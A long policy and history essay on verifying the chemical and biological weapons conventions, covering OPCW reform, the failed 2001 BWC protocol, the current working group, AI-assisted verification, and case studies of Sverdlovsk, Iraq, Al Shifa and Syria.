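Member states will next review the whole convention in 2028. In October 2026, the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called for states to strengthen and update verification in time for that review. The UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* went further. It welcomed the return to 241 inspections but asked for "substantial reform", without specifying which rules Britain wanted to change. A smaller reform has made more progress. The Executive Council has backed a decision to improve the OPCW's capacity to analyse biological toxins, which investigators need to identify before they can say whether anyone used them.

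The OPCW has also been studying artificial intelligence, and a working group of its scientific advisers set out possible uses in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group's most practical proposal is to use AI to digitise old and new declarations, extract the figures and look for inconsistencies, with staff checking the results. A program could, for instance, compare twenty years of a country's reported imports with its neighbours' reported exports, which would be slow work for a person. The group also suggests using AI to interpret complicated laboratory results and to analyse satellite images and other public information, the latter mainly to prepare missions and keep inspectors safe.

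These tools would probably make routine verification cheaper and more consistent. They would help less with undeclared sites, unless governments let the OPCW use public information to look for such sites as well as to plan visits. An anomaly in a declaration may also be a false alarm, so somebody still has to ask the government for an explanation.

The working group found that AI could also make inspectors' work harder. Chemists already use it to plan how to make a compound and to predict how toxic it will be, and some laboratories combine it with robots that carry out the experiments. Many of these systems can run under remote control. The group warns that such systems could reduce the need for human expertise and change the traditional signs of chemical weapons work. An inspector used to looking for specialised staff and equipment on one site might find an ordinary automated laboratory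 whose customer is in another country. The group recommends that the OPCW monitor these laboratories, test realistic cases and develop indicators of misuse to share with governments.

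## Why does the biological convention have no inspectors?

The negotiators of 1971 left inspectors out of the Biological Weapons Convention because Britain and the Soviet Union thought inspection would not work, and the United States thought it was unnecessary. Member states have since tried to fix this. They agreed to exchange annual declarations, asked experts to study verification, and spent more than six years negotiating a supplementary treaty with inspectors, but the negotiations failed in 2001. They have been trying again since 2022, but so far they have only the declarations, which nobody checks. The lack of inspectors is partly due to biology, where there is much less to measure than in chemistry. That would make inspections weak, but the reasons for having none are mostly political.

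### What makes germs harder to inspect than chemicals

Inspectors can check a chemical plant for missing tonnes because the plant uses up its chemicals. Germs reproduce, so this kind of accounting doesn't work for them. A laboratory can keep a small, easily justified culture and grow a larger stock when it wants one. It can also destroy the larger stock quickly, and the destruction looks like good hygiene because every careful laboratory sterilises its waste and equipment. Toxins are a little easier to account for because they don't reproduce, although the organisms that make them do.

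Holding more of a biological agent than peaceful purposes justify is still a breach of Article I. But a government planning to use germs as weapons need not hold that much until shortly before using them, and inspectors would have to arrive in that interval to find the excess.

The equipment does not reveal its purpose either. Companies grow microbes in closed tanks to make vaccines, antibiotics, food ingredients and beer, and a weapons programme could use similar tanks. Sealed rooms and filtered air protect workers from dangerous germs whatever the germs are for.

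Sampling also proves less about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Sarin does not occur in nature, so a trace of it suggests that someone made it. The anthrax bacterium lives in soil in many parts of the world, so a positive sample may only mean that infected cattle once grazed there. An outbreak of disease could be natural, accidental or deliberate. Genetic analysis can often show which known strain a sample resembles, and sometimes that somebody has altered it, but vaccine researchers also alter strains.

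Defensive research is probably the hardest case. The convention permits "protective" work, and scientists can't show that a vaccine protects against a germ without exposing vaccinated animals to it. An attacker would want some of the same results. An offensive programme looks different once it starts preparing munitions, but in its early years an outsider might see the same experiments as in a defensive one.

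A large biological weapons programme can still be detected, because it needs money, staff and test sites, and a cover story for each. Investigators eventually exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Biological inspectors would therefore have to work more like auditors than chemists, comparing a laboratory's stated work with its budget, its purchases and what its employees say.

### Declarations that nobody checks

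In 1986 the members agreed on confidence-building measures, a set of forms on which each government reports certain activities every year. They expanded the forms in 1991 and have revised them since. The forms cover:

- high-containment laboratories and national biodefence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- policy on publishing biological research
- relevant laws and export rules
- any offensive or defensive programmes since 1946
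- plants that make human vaccines

These are mostly the places and events that a suspicious neighbour would ask about. A government that reports its defence laboratory before anyone asks looks less secretive, and its report gives analysts a baseline. If the laboratory's staff later triples and the government reports no new project, analysts have a reason to ask why.

The exchange is a political commitment, not a treaty duty, so nothing happens to a state that ignores it. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members filed in any one year, and the share has only recently risen to a little over half. CBW Events, a reporting service run by the researcher Richard Guthrie, counted 184 members in 2022, so dozens still do not file. Some that do file keep their answers off the public website.

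However, a state's failure to file is poor evidence that it is breaking the convention. Many of the states that don't file have few laboratories to report and no official with time to fill in the forms. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends training, a network of helpers and permission to complete the forms in stages. These measures should produce more returns, but they would not make the returns more reliable, because nobody would have the right to visit a laboratory and compare it with its form. A dishonest government would omit its weapons laboratory or declare it as a defensive one.

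### What the VEREX experts concluded

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to examine verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific journals, comparing trade figures and studying satellite photographs. Others, such as interviews, audits, sampling and equipment inspections, required a visit.

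The experts had to consider how well each measure could distinguish prohibited activity from permitted activity, which is what matters for a ban based on purpose. No measure was good enough on its own. A satellite can photograph a building but not the work inside it. A sample may identify a germ without showing why the laboratory has it, and an employee interviewed by inspectors may lie or not know the answer.

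The experts thought combinations of measures would work better. If a plant claims to make veterinary vaccine, auditors can look for customers, inspectors can check whether it has bottling and quality control of the right size, and interviewers can ask the staff which animals they have tested it on. A cover story would have to survive all three checks. The group concluded that the measures could help, to varying degrees, to make states' activities more transparent and so increase confidence that the states were complying.

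VEREX's conclusion was encouraging but modest, so supporters and opponents of a verification treaty could both quote it. VEREX did not claim that inspectors could reliably find a hidden programme. It also did not estimate how often a combination of measures would miss a violator or cast suspicion on an honest laboratory. Governments needed those estimates before deciding whether inspections were worth the intrusion.

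### The draft protocol

A special conference in September 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate legally binding measures, which soon took the form of a protocol, or supplementary treaty. The work went slowly. In a March 1997 draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), much of the section on declarations was still in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. One sentence required a first declaration within "[60]" days of the "[verification] protocol" coming into force. The negotiators had not settled the deadline, or even whether to call the protocol a verification measure.

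In March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages. It had four main elements:

- compulsory declarations of biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some work with listed agents
- short visits to declared sites, some of them chosen at random, and a procedure for clearing up doubtful declarations
- investigations of suspicious facilities and of alleged attacks, at a member's request
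- an organisation with its own inspectors

The list of agents, like the chemical schedules, would have helped determine what governments had to declare, not what was banned. Russia also wanted to agree definitions and threshold quantities. Western governments resisted, largely because violators could have claimed that quantities below a threshold were legal.

The protocol would have been weaker than the chemical convention in one important respect. A challenge inspection of a chemical site goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it. Tóth's text would have required a majority vote in favour of investigating a biological facility, so a country with enough allies on the council could have avoided an investigation.

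### Why the United States rejected it

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the draft protocol, even if it were redrafted. He objected mainly that the protocol would do little to detect or deter violations. So many sites could support a weapons programme that governments could not declare them all, and a violator could work at an undeclared one. At a declared site, inspectors would see equipment and cultures with a legitimate use. A report of no violations might then give a guilty government more credibility than it deserved.

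He also argued that the visits would put secrets at risk. An enemy could learn from American biodefence laboratories which germs the army was preparing for and where its protection was weak. A drug company's rival might learn about a valuable strain or production method, which the company may be unable to protect once someone has seen it. The United States had a large biodefence programme and the world's leading biotechnology industry, so it had more to lose than most countries. American officials also worried that other countries would use the protocol to challenge export controls on biological equipment.

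Supporters of the protocol, who included most of America's European allies, replied that it was meant to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that nobody had promised it would be certain to detect cheating. On secrecy, they pointed out that the host government would control what visitors saw during a routine visit, and that chemical companies had been hosting foreign inspectors since 1997. Some added that the United States had little standing to complain that the visits were weak, because its own negotiators had worked to limit them.

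The same inspections could be both too weak and too intrusive, although critics also found it odd to say so. An honest laboratory may reveal a great deal to inspectors, while a violator hides its illegal work elsewhere. The main difficulty for the protocol's supporters was that their answer on secrecy made violations harder to detect. If a host could close a room to protect a vaccine, it could also hide a weapon there.

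The best argument for the protocol was about declarations. Without a protocol, a government that finds a secret high-containment laboratory in another country has to argue about what the laboratory is for. Under the protocol, failing to declare the laboratory could itself have been a violation, as failing to declare a Novichok laboratory now is under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A violator would have had to either declare the site and accept visits or hide it and risk exposure. Forcing that choice would have had some value, but Mahley's objections reduce it, because the protocol would have allowed many smaller laboratories to go undeclared.

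The American case was a reasonable warning against expecting too much of the protocol, but a weaker reason for having no inspectors at all. The United States compared the protocol with reliable verification, when the actual alternative was voluntary forms. Whether the protocol was worth adopting depends on how much American laboratories would have revealed to inspectors. Practice visits could have helped settle that, but governments had run too few for either side to be confident.

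The Ad Hoc Group broke up in August 2001 without agreeing on a report. Other governments could have adopted the protocol without the United States, but few wanted to accept duties that it had avoided, and several also had doubts about the text. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The members adjourned for a year to avoid an open failure, and they have never formally ended the mandate.

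### The working group since 2022

For two decades afterwards, the members mostly discussed other subjects, such as national laws and laboratory security. The American position softened in 2021, when Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, proposed a new expert working group. The 2022 review conference created a broader group, open to all members, to cover seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block its report.

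The group's draft of October 2025 recommends another working group, on compliance and verification, but would not create inspectors. The new group would consider compulsory declarations, visits, investigations and a possible permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference after next, which CBW Events expects in 2032, or to a special conference if members called one sooner. The draft would also enlarge the convention's support office from four staff to seven.

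The draft also encourages governments to test verification measures with industry and report the results, which would begin to fill the gap that VEREX left. But it says measures should be able to provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance", which is a demanding standard. Inspectors might well find evidence of a violation, but evidence of compliance is harder to produce because a lawful culture could be made into a weapon the following month.

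Negotiators have been agreeing on the text quickly by the convention's standards. When their December 2025 session ended, they had only just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft, CBW Events reported. By February 2026 they had provisionally agreed on about 70 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). At the end of the August session the figure was 93.5 per cent, including passages that delegates had agreed on only in informal talks.

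The percentage makes the negotiation look closer to success than it may be, because it measures the amount of text agreed, and the remaining text includes some of the most serious disagreements. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that governments need not stand by any agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. The second day of the August session began with 90.6 per cent agreed, so the rest of the week added only about three percentage points.

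One dispute is over whether verification measures might be legally binding. The 2022 mandate, which members adopted by consensus, refers to "possible legally-binding measures", but in August the United States raised questions about the term. The distinction matters because a government can refuse a voluntary visit without breaking any promise, so others learn little from the refusal, whereas refusing a visit required by a binding rule would itself be a violation. The Dutch diplomat coordinating the talks on verification listed the issue among the remaining difficulties on 20 August, and CBW Events does not record that it was settled the next day.

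He had more success getting agreement on what the proposed verification group should discuss. On 21 August the members accepted three paragraphs that follow Article I of the convention. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, he explained that they cover prohibited activities, then agents and toxins "including quantities", and finally equipment and means of delivery. This ties the future talks to the purpose-based definition instead of a list of germs. But he had deliberately kept the wording general, and it does not specify how anyone would judge whether a quantity was justified.

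The talks on trade produced a separate dispute about purpose. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. Some delegations wanted the text to protect "peaceful uses" and others "purposes not prohibited under the Convention". Both phrases had precedents, since Article X of the convention provides for cooperation for "peaceful purposes", and past review conferences called for export controls that allow transfers only for purposes the convention does not prohibit.

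The two phrases may differ most for military biodefence. An army's vaccine laboratory clearly has a purpose that the convention does not prohibit, but a government could dispute whether its work is a peaceful use. The wording might therefore affect who can claim a right to buy a fermenter. The Netherlands foresaw in 1970 that governments would read "peaceful" differently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described transfer controls as deeply contested after the August session.

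Members did settle the section on confidence-building measures that week. Russia had wanted them to consider its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad. Under the compromise, members can discuss such proposals without adopting them.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the draft. The United States has also held up individual paragraphs, including one on who may donate money. Five working days remain, in the final session from 7 to 11 December 2026. All the members then meet from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

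According to another United Nations transcript, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic about December but that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. He may have been trying to frighten delegates into compromise. Still, many governments would be reluctant to pay for four more years of talks after a failure. Some delegates have already wondered privately about moving the work to another forum. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The Protocol might help with investigating attacks, since it bans use, but it would be a poor basis for inspecting laboratories because it does not ban possession.

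### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, Trump (2025) announced an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The United States had opposed verification machinery for more than twenty years, so this looked like a change of policy. But *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary published on the disarmament website The Trench, complained that Trump had given the subject less than two minutes and offered little substance.

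American officials returned to the idea in August 2026, at an event in Geneva they organised with Germany. According to the description UNODA published, participants would discuss practical near-term uses of AI, and further opportunities once the models mature and more data is available. Neither Trump's announcement nor this description specified what a verification system would monitor. It might be used to analyse declarations and scientific papers, track purchases, detect unusual outbreaks or monitor the inside of laboratories, and these uses would raise very different problems.

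Software that compared documents would be the easiest to accept. It could flag a vaccine plant that was buying far more growth medium than its sales could explain, which is relevant to the treaty's test of quantity. But it would depend on declarations that nearly half of the members don't file, and on records that a violator can falsify. A program that searched for unusual outbreaks might give early warning of an attack or an accident, but someone would still have to establish whether the outbreak was deliberate, accidental or natural. Cameras and sensors inside laboratories would collect the most useful evidence, but they would revive the American objections of 2001, since they could record biodefence work and trade secrets all year round.

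Like human analysts, these systems would infer purpose from indicators rather than observe it. They might do so faster and from more data, but with the same risk of false alarms. A government would want to know who had trained a system that flagged its laboratory, and on what evidence. Someone would then have to visit the laboratory and ask for an explanation. Under the current convention, no one can insist on such a visit unless the Security Council orders it.

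## How were hidden weapons programmes found, and when was suspicion wrong?

The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it came into force in 1975, but outsiders could not prove this until the early 1990s. Iraq and Syria also hid programmes from inspectors. In Sudan, the United States hit a medicine factory with cruise missiles because of a suspicion that was probably wrong. In each case, somebody claimed that the suspicious activity had a lawful purpose, and other people had to find out whether that was true.

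### The Soviet Union: a vaccine agency and a story about meat

In the early 1970s, soon after signing the convention, the Soviet leadership expanded its germ weapons programme and placed much of it in a new organisation called Biopreparat. Officially, Biopreparat developed vaccines and other medicines for the civilian economy, and it did make some. Its civilian institutes worked alongside secret military laboratories, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk.

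The cover was plausible because Soviet vaccine research was real. According to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*, Soviet scientists tested an anthrax vaccine on more than two million farm animals. They also made the harmless vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics, so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. The same change in a virulent strain would make the disease much harder to treat.

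In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. They said all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases.

American intelligence agencies heard rumours of an accident from Soviet émigrés in October 1979. They went back to satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. By about 1980, the CIA considered the evidence of a leak circumstantial but compelling. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified documents.

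The agencies were right about the leak but wrong about some details. The CIA gave weight to reports that the army had handled the outbreak almost alone, whereas later investigators found that soldiers took little or no part in the medical response. The agencies also thought infected meat must have caused the later deaths, because people kept dying for nearly two months, but inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness.

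Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later helped analyse the chemical convention, reviewed the intelligence for the CIA and doubted it. In 1988 he called the meat story "completely plausible". He was wrong, but his doubts were understandable, because the US government had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a fungal toxin, "yellow rain", over Southeast Asia. Investigators never substantiated that charge, and the samples turned out to contain a great deal of bee excrement.

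### What the map of Sverdlovsk proved

Russia let Meselson and a team of researchers into the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

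The investigators knew where 66 of the patients lived and worked, and they mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Farther along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, one of them 50 kilometres from the compound.

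The team then worked out the date. Five patients who lived and worked outside the affected area had attended army reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base next to Compound 19. The first recorded illness was on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the line of cases only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the airport's wind reports gave that direction. Contaminated meat would not explain why people fell ill along a line that matched one day's wind.

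Meselson called the results "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. They were very good proof of a leak from Compound 19, but they did not show what the compound was for. Military officials said the laboratory had been developing a better vaccine, which is a permitted purpose.

The quantity released might have shown what the facility was for, since a vaccine laboratory needs far less than a weapons plant. Meselson put it at somewhere between a few milligrams and a gram, which could have come from defensive research. American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's estimate. Both sides relied on models of how spores disperse and infect people, so the quantity remained in dispute, and with it the facility's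 purpose.

### Insiders and failed visits

People from inside the programme filled this gap. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work on weapons, including drug-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. He said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. According to later accounts from people involved in the programme, retold in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the accident happened because somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours.

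In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George Bush that the American accusations were true. Yeltsin later said that the head of the KGB had ordered an end to the work in Sverdlovsk after the outbreak. He said he had believed the work was over until he learned that the laboratories had moved. If that is true, even a senior official with good reason to ask could be deceived.

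The replacement production plant was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which let American scientists and officials visit in 1995. Wampler and Blanton give its estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. That is far more than any vaccine programme needs, so by then the case no longer depended on testimony.

Some Russian officials still denied it. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defence ministry said that Compound 19 had stored only a few ampoules of anthrax for vaccine tests. He conceded that a workshop there had copied American germ bombs, but said this was well before the outbreak and was meant to teach the army how to assess an attack. He also said that, according to his own computer analysis, the most likely cause of the deaths was sabotage by outsiders.

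Site visits contributed much less. After Pasechnik's defection, the Soviet government let a British and American team into four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors saw a chamber for testing explosive dispersal and far more capacity than the stated work seemed to need, but no weapons, and their hosts kept them out of some rooms. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each side could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites would follow.

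The first part went ahead in 1993 and early 1994. Western teams visited several Russian plants, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States, including some belonging to the drug company Pfizer. American drug companies disliked the visits and later cited them when opposing the 2001 protocol. The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the visits stopped. Western inspectors have still not been inside Russia's main military biological laboratories, so it remains partly unknown what those laboratories did and when they stopped.

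The outside world waited ten years after the outbreak for a well-placed defector, thirteen for an official admission and fifteen for the study that traced the leak. The biological convention had no inspectors, but even if it had, routine visits to Biopreparat's declared vaccine plants might not have shortened the wait by much.

### Iraq: too much food for bacteria

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that it did. Iraq denied having had biological weapons, but soon admitted to some military research on germs, though not to making any weapons.

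UNSCOM inspectors first visited Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, in 1991. Iraq said the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes. The site was remote and heavily fenced, with widely spaced buildings and bunkers, which seemed excessive for a feed plant. But the fermenters could have made feed, and for several years inspectors kept returning without being able to prove their suspicions.

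The inspectors made progress by tracking growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria. Using information from suppliers and other governments, they established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year to diagnose infections, so this was enough for about 195 years, although the medium keeps for only about five years.

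The packaging was also suspicious, because hospital laboratories normally buy the powder in jars of a kilogram or less, since it spoils once opened, but Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The inspectors could find only about 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraqi officials said that the health ministry had ordered too much and sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it in 1991. Riots did take place that year, but 17 tonnes was about 85 years' supply.

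This applies the types and quantities test to a supply that is itself harmless. Inspectors can keep useful accounts of the medium that germs grow in, though not of the germs themselves. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably bought the medium to make weapons agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam, though it still denied putting them in weapons.

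That August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq, presumably expecting him to tell everything, quickly admitted more. It said it had made some 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax, and had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germs or toxins. Iraqi officials also took the inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found crates holding more than half a million pages of documents, which the officials accused Kamel of hiding. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam.

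The investigation had taken a little over four years, and UNSCOM had powers that inspectors don't have under any ordinary treaty. It could go anywhere, without the long warning given before a challenge inspection, and could copy or remove documents. It had its own helicopters and the use of an American spy plane. Iraq could not sell oil freely until the Security Council was satisfied, and it had just lost a war to some of the Council's members. Inspectors with fewer powers could have made the same calculations about growth medium, but Iraq might have dismissed their questions.

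### When the same methods misled

Iraq claimed to have destroyed its germ weapons secretly in the summer of 1991, but it had kept few records, so inspectors could never fully match what it had made with what it said it had destroyed. By 2002 the American and British governments were treating the unaccounted-for stocks as probably hidden, because Iraq had lied about such a discrepancy before. This time the discrepancy was mostly due to poor record-keeping.

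Insiders also gave misleading evidence. An Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, described mobile germ laboratories mounted on lorries. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found some old chemical munitions but no such laboratories or weapons stockpile, and Curveball later admitted making the story up. Kamel, by contrast, had correctly told his questioners in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but this had much less influence than his evidence about past production.

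The two investigations differed in how far anyone could check the evidence. Supplier records confirmed the figures for growth medium, and the documents at the chicken farm confirmed much of what Iraq admitted after Kamel's defection. The American agencies that relied on Curveball had not questioned him themselves, and UN inspectors back in Iraq in the winter of 2002–03 found nothing to support his account.

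### Sudan: a soil sample from Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al Shifa factory in Khartoum and killed a night watchman. Sudan said the factory made medicines for people and animals. The United States said the factory was involved in making VX, a nerve gas, and had links to Osama bin Laden.

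The physical evidence was a single soil sample. An agent working for the CIA had collected it near the factory in December 1997, and a laboratory had found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used in one method of making VX. EMPTA is in the chemical convention's Schedule 2 and had no established large-scale commercial use, so finding it was a good reason to investigate. But chemists had proposed it for a few civilian products, and some critics wondered whether the laboratory had mistaken the residue of a related pesticide for EMPTA.

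Even a perfect analysis could not have shown whether the EMPTA in the soil came from the factory, a passing lorry, another site or the man who collected the sample. OPCW inspectors split their samples, leave a portion with the inspected state and send the rest to at least two laboratories. The CIA, by contrast, had a single sample with a secret chain of custody, and the American government never released the soil or the full results.

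Other parts of the American case were soon discredited. Officials had said the factory sold no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers, and a UN committee had approved its contract to send veterinary drugs to Iraq. They had connected its owner with bin Laden before discovering that the factory had changed hands about five months earlier. Engineers who had helped to build or run it said they had seen no sign of weapons work. Journalists found medicine bottles throughout the ruins.

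The new owner, Salah Idris, hired a chemist from Boston University, who found no EMPTA in samples from the site. The chemist was working for Idris's lawyers, and rain and fire might have removed some traces. Still, others could challenge his results in a way they could not challenge the CIA's. Idris sued the American government for freezing his bank accounts, and in May 1999 it released the accounts without defending its accusation in court.

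Sudan had asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed this. The United States could not have demanded a challenge inspection before the attack, because Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until the following year. But the United States could have sought other access, or at least collected a second sample.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although senior officials from the time still stood by it. Nobody has proved that the factory never had contact with a weapons chemical, but the balance of evidence shifted against the accusation within weeks, once outsiders could visit the site and talk to people who knew it. If the American government had shared its doubts before the strike as freely as its suspicions, it might have noticed how much its case depended on one soil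 sample.

### Syria: a declaration that did not add up

Syria joined the chemical convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The attack killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Syria denied responsibility but, under threat of American air strikes, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries destroyed the chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the facilities.

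Bashar al-Assad's government then claimed that it had nothing left to declare. But when the OPCW's experts compared its declaration with documents, samples and interviews, they found quantities that did not match and activities that Syria had left out. Syria repeatedly amended the declaration, which sometimes resolved one question but raised another. By May 2026, the experts had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agent and munitions.

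Visits under Assad could not settle these issues. In November 2017 OPCW inspectors went to a government research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, and saw nothing inconsistent with the treaty. Five months later the United States, Britain and France bombed the centre, saying it was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. A sample that inspectors took there in late 2018 contained a Schedule 2 chemical, and Syria never gave an explanation that satisfied them.

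Chemical attacks also exposed hidden weapons programmes. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Inspectors had kept samples of a sarin precursor from Syria's stockpile, taken during routine disarmament work before the stockpile was destroyed in 2014. Impurities in the samples matched those in the sarin from the town. Syria had supposedly given up its whole stock, so it must have kept some of the precursor back or made more in the same way.

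Chlorine has no comparable fingerprint, and Syria was entitled to own as much as its waterworks needed. Investigators therefore had to rely on evidence of how it was delivered. In several attacks, witnesses saw or heard helicopters, which only the government side had, and cylinders had crashed through roofs. This evidence revealed the chlorine's purpose only once it was used as a weapon, too late to protect the victims.

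In 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member state of breaking the ban on use, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). The Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had, including any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". This wording directly states the general purpose criterion. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the members suspended its voting rights.

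### What the new government has opened

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW back. Syria had already declared 26 sites, and the inspectors had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the weapons programme. By January 2026 they had visited 23 locations, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Four months later they thought at least four of the sites visited might be ones Assad should have declared. That is a high proportion, although the inspectors did not choose sites at random.

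Buried barrels had deteriorated, but samples from them contained chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors also faced landmines and air strikes, and in March 2026 worsening regional security forced them to leave Syria for some weeks.

In May they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets in the coastal and central regions. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The next month the government corrected the old declaration by adding a production facility, two storage sites and the munitions, according to the foreign minister's account in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In July Syria regained its rights. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era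 chemical weapons* notes that in August Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs under OPCW supervision, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

The government has also given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of records and access to witnesses. In early November 2026 inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). They have yet to visit most of the roughly 100 suspected sites, so nobody can yet say exactly how much Assad kept.

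Russia, which supported Assad, rejects much of this. At the Security Council in January 2026, its delegate accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and using "mock witnesses". When the new munitions came to light, Russia questioned how quickly the organisation was assigning blame, according to UN News' *Syria*. Syria's new government has a motive to incriminate the one it overthrew, so the OPCW has to document where each object came from. But the OPCW had been listing gaps in Assad's accounts for ten years before the new government existed, and the new finds fit the suspicions it recorded then.

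### Did insiders, accounts and attacks reveal more than visits?

Many arms control specialists think that insiders, gaps in accounts and use of the weapons reveal a forbidden purpose more often than site visits alone.

| Case | Site visits | Insiders | Accounts | Use or accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Raised suspicion, found no weapons | Revealed the purpose | Played little part | Proved a leak, left its purpose open |
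| Iraq, 1991–95 | Raised suspicion for four years | Led to the admission of filled weapons | Led to the admission of production | None for germ weapons |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Found no active programme, correctly | Curveball lied | Gaps misled governments | None |
| Sudan | Undermined the accusation after the attack | Engineers undermined the accusation | Sales supported the owner | None |
| Syria | Inconclusive under Assad, productive after him | Documents and former experts are filling gaps | Showed the declaration was unreliable | Showed that Syria still had chemical weapons |

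The view holds up well for catching a guilty government. No visit on its own exposed the Soviet, Iraqi or Syrian programme while the government was hiding it. In Iraq before 1995, inspectors had all the powers they could want and had been inside the right building, but they needed import figures from elsewhere to make much sense of what they had seen there.

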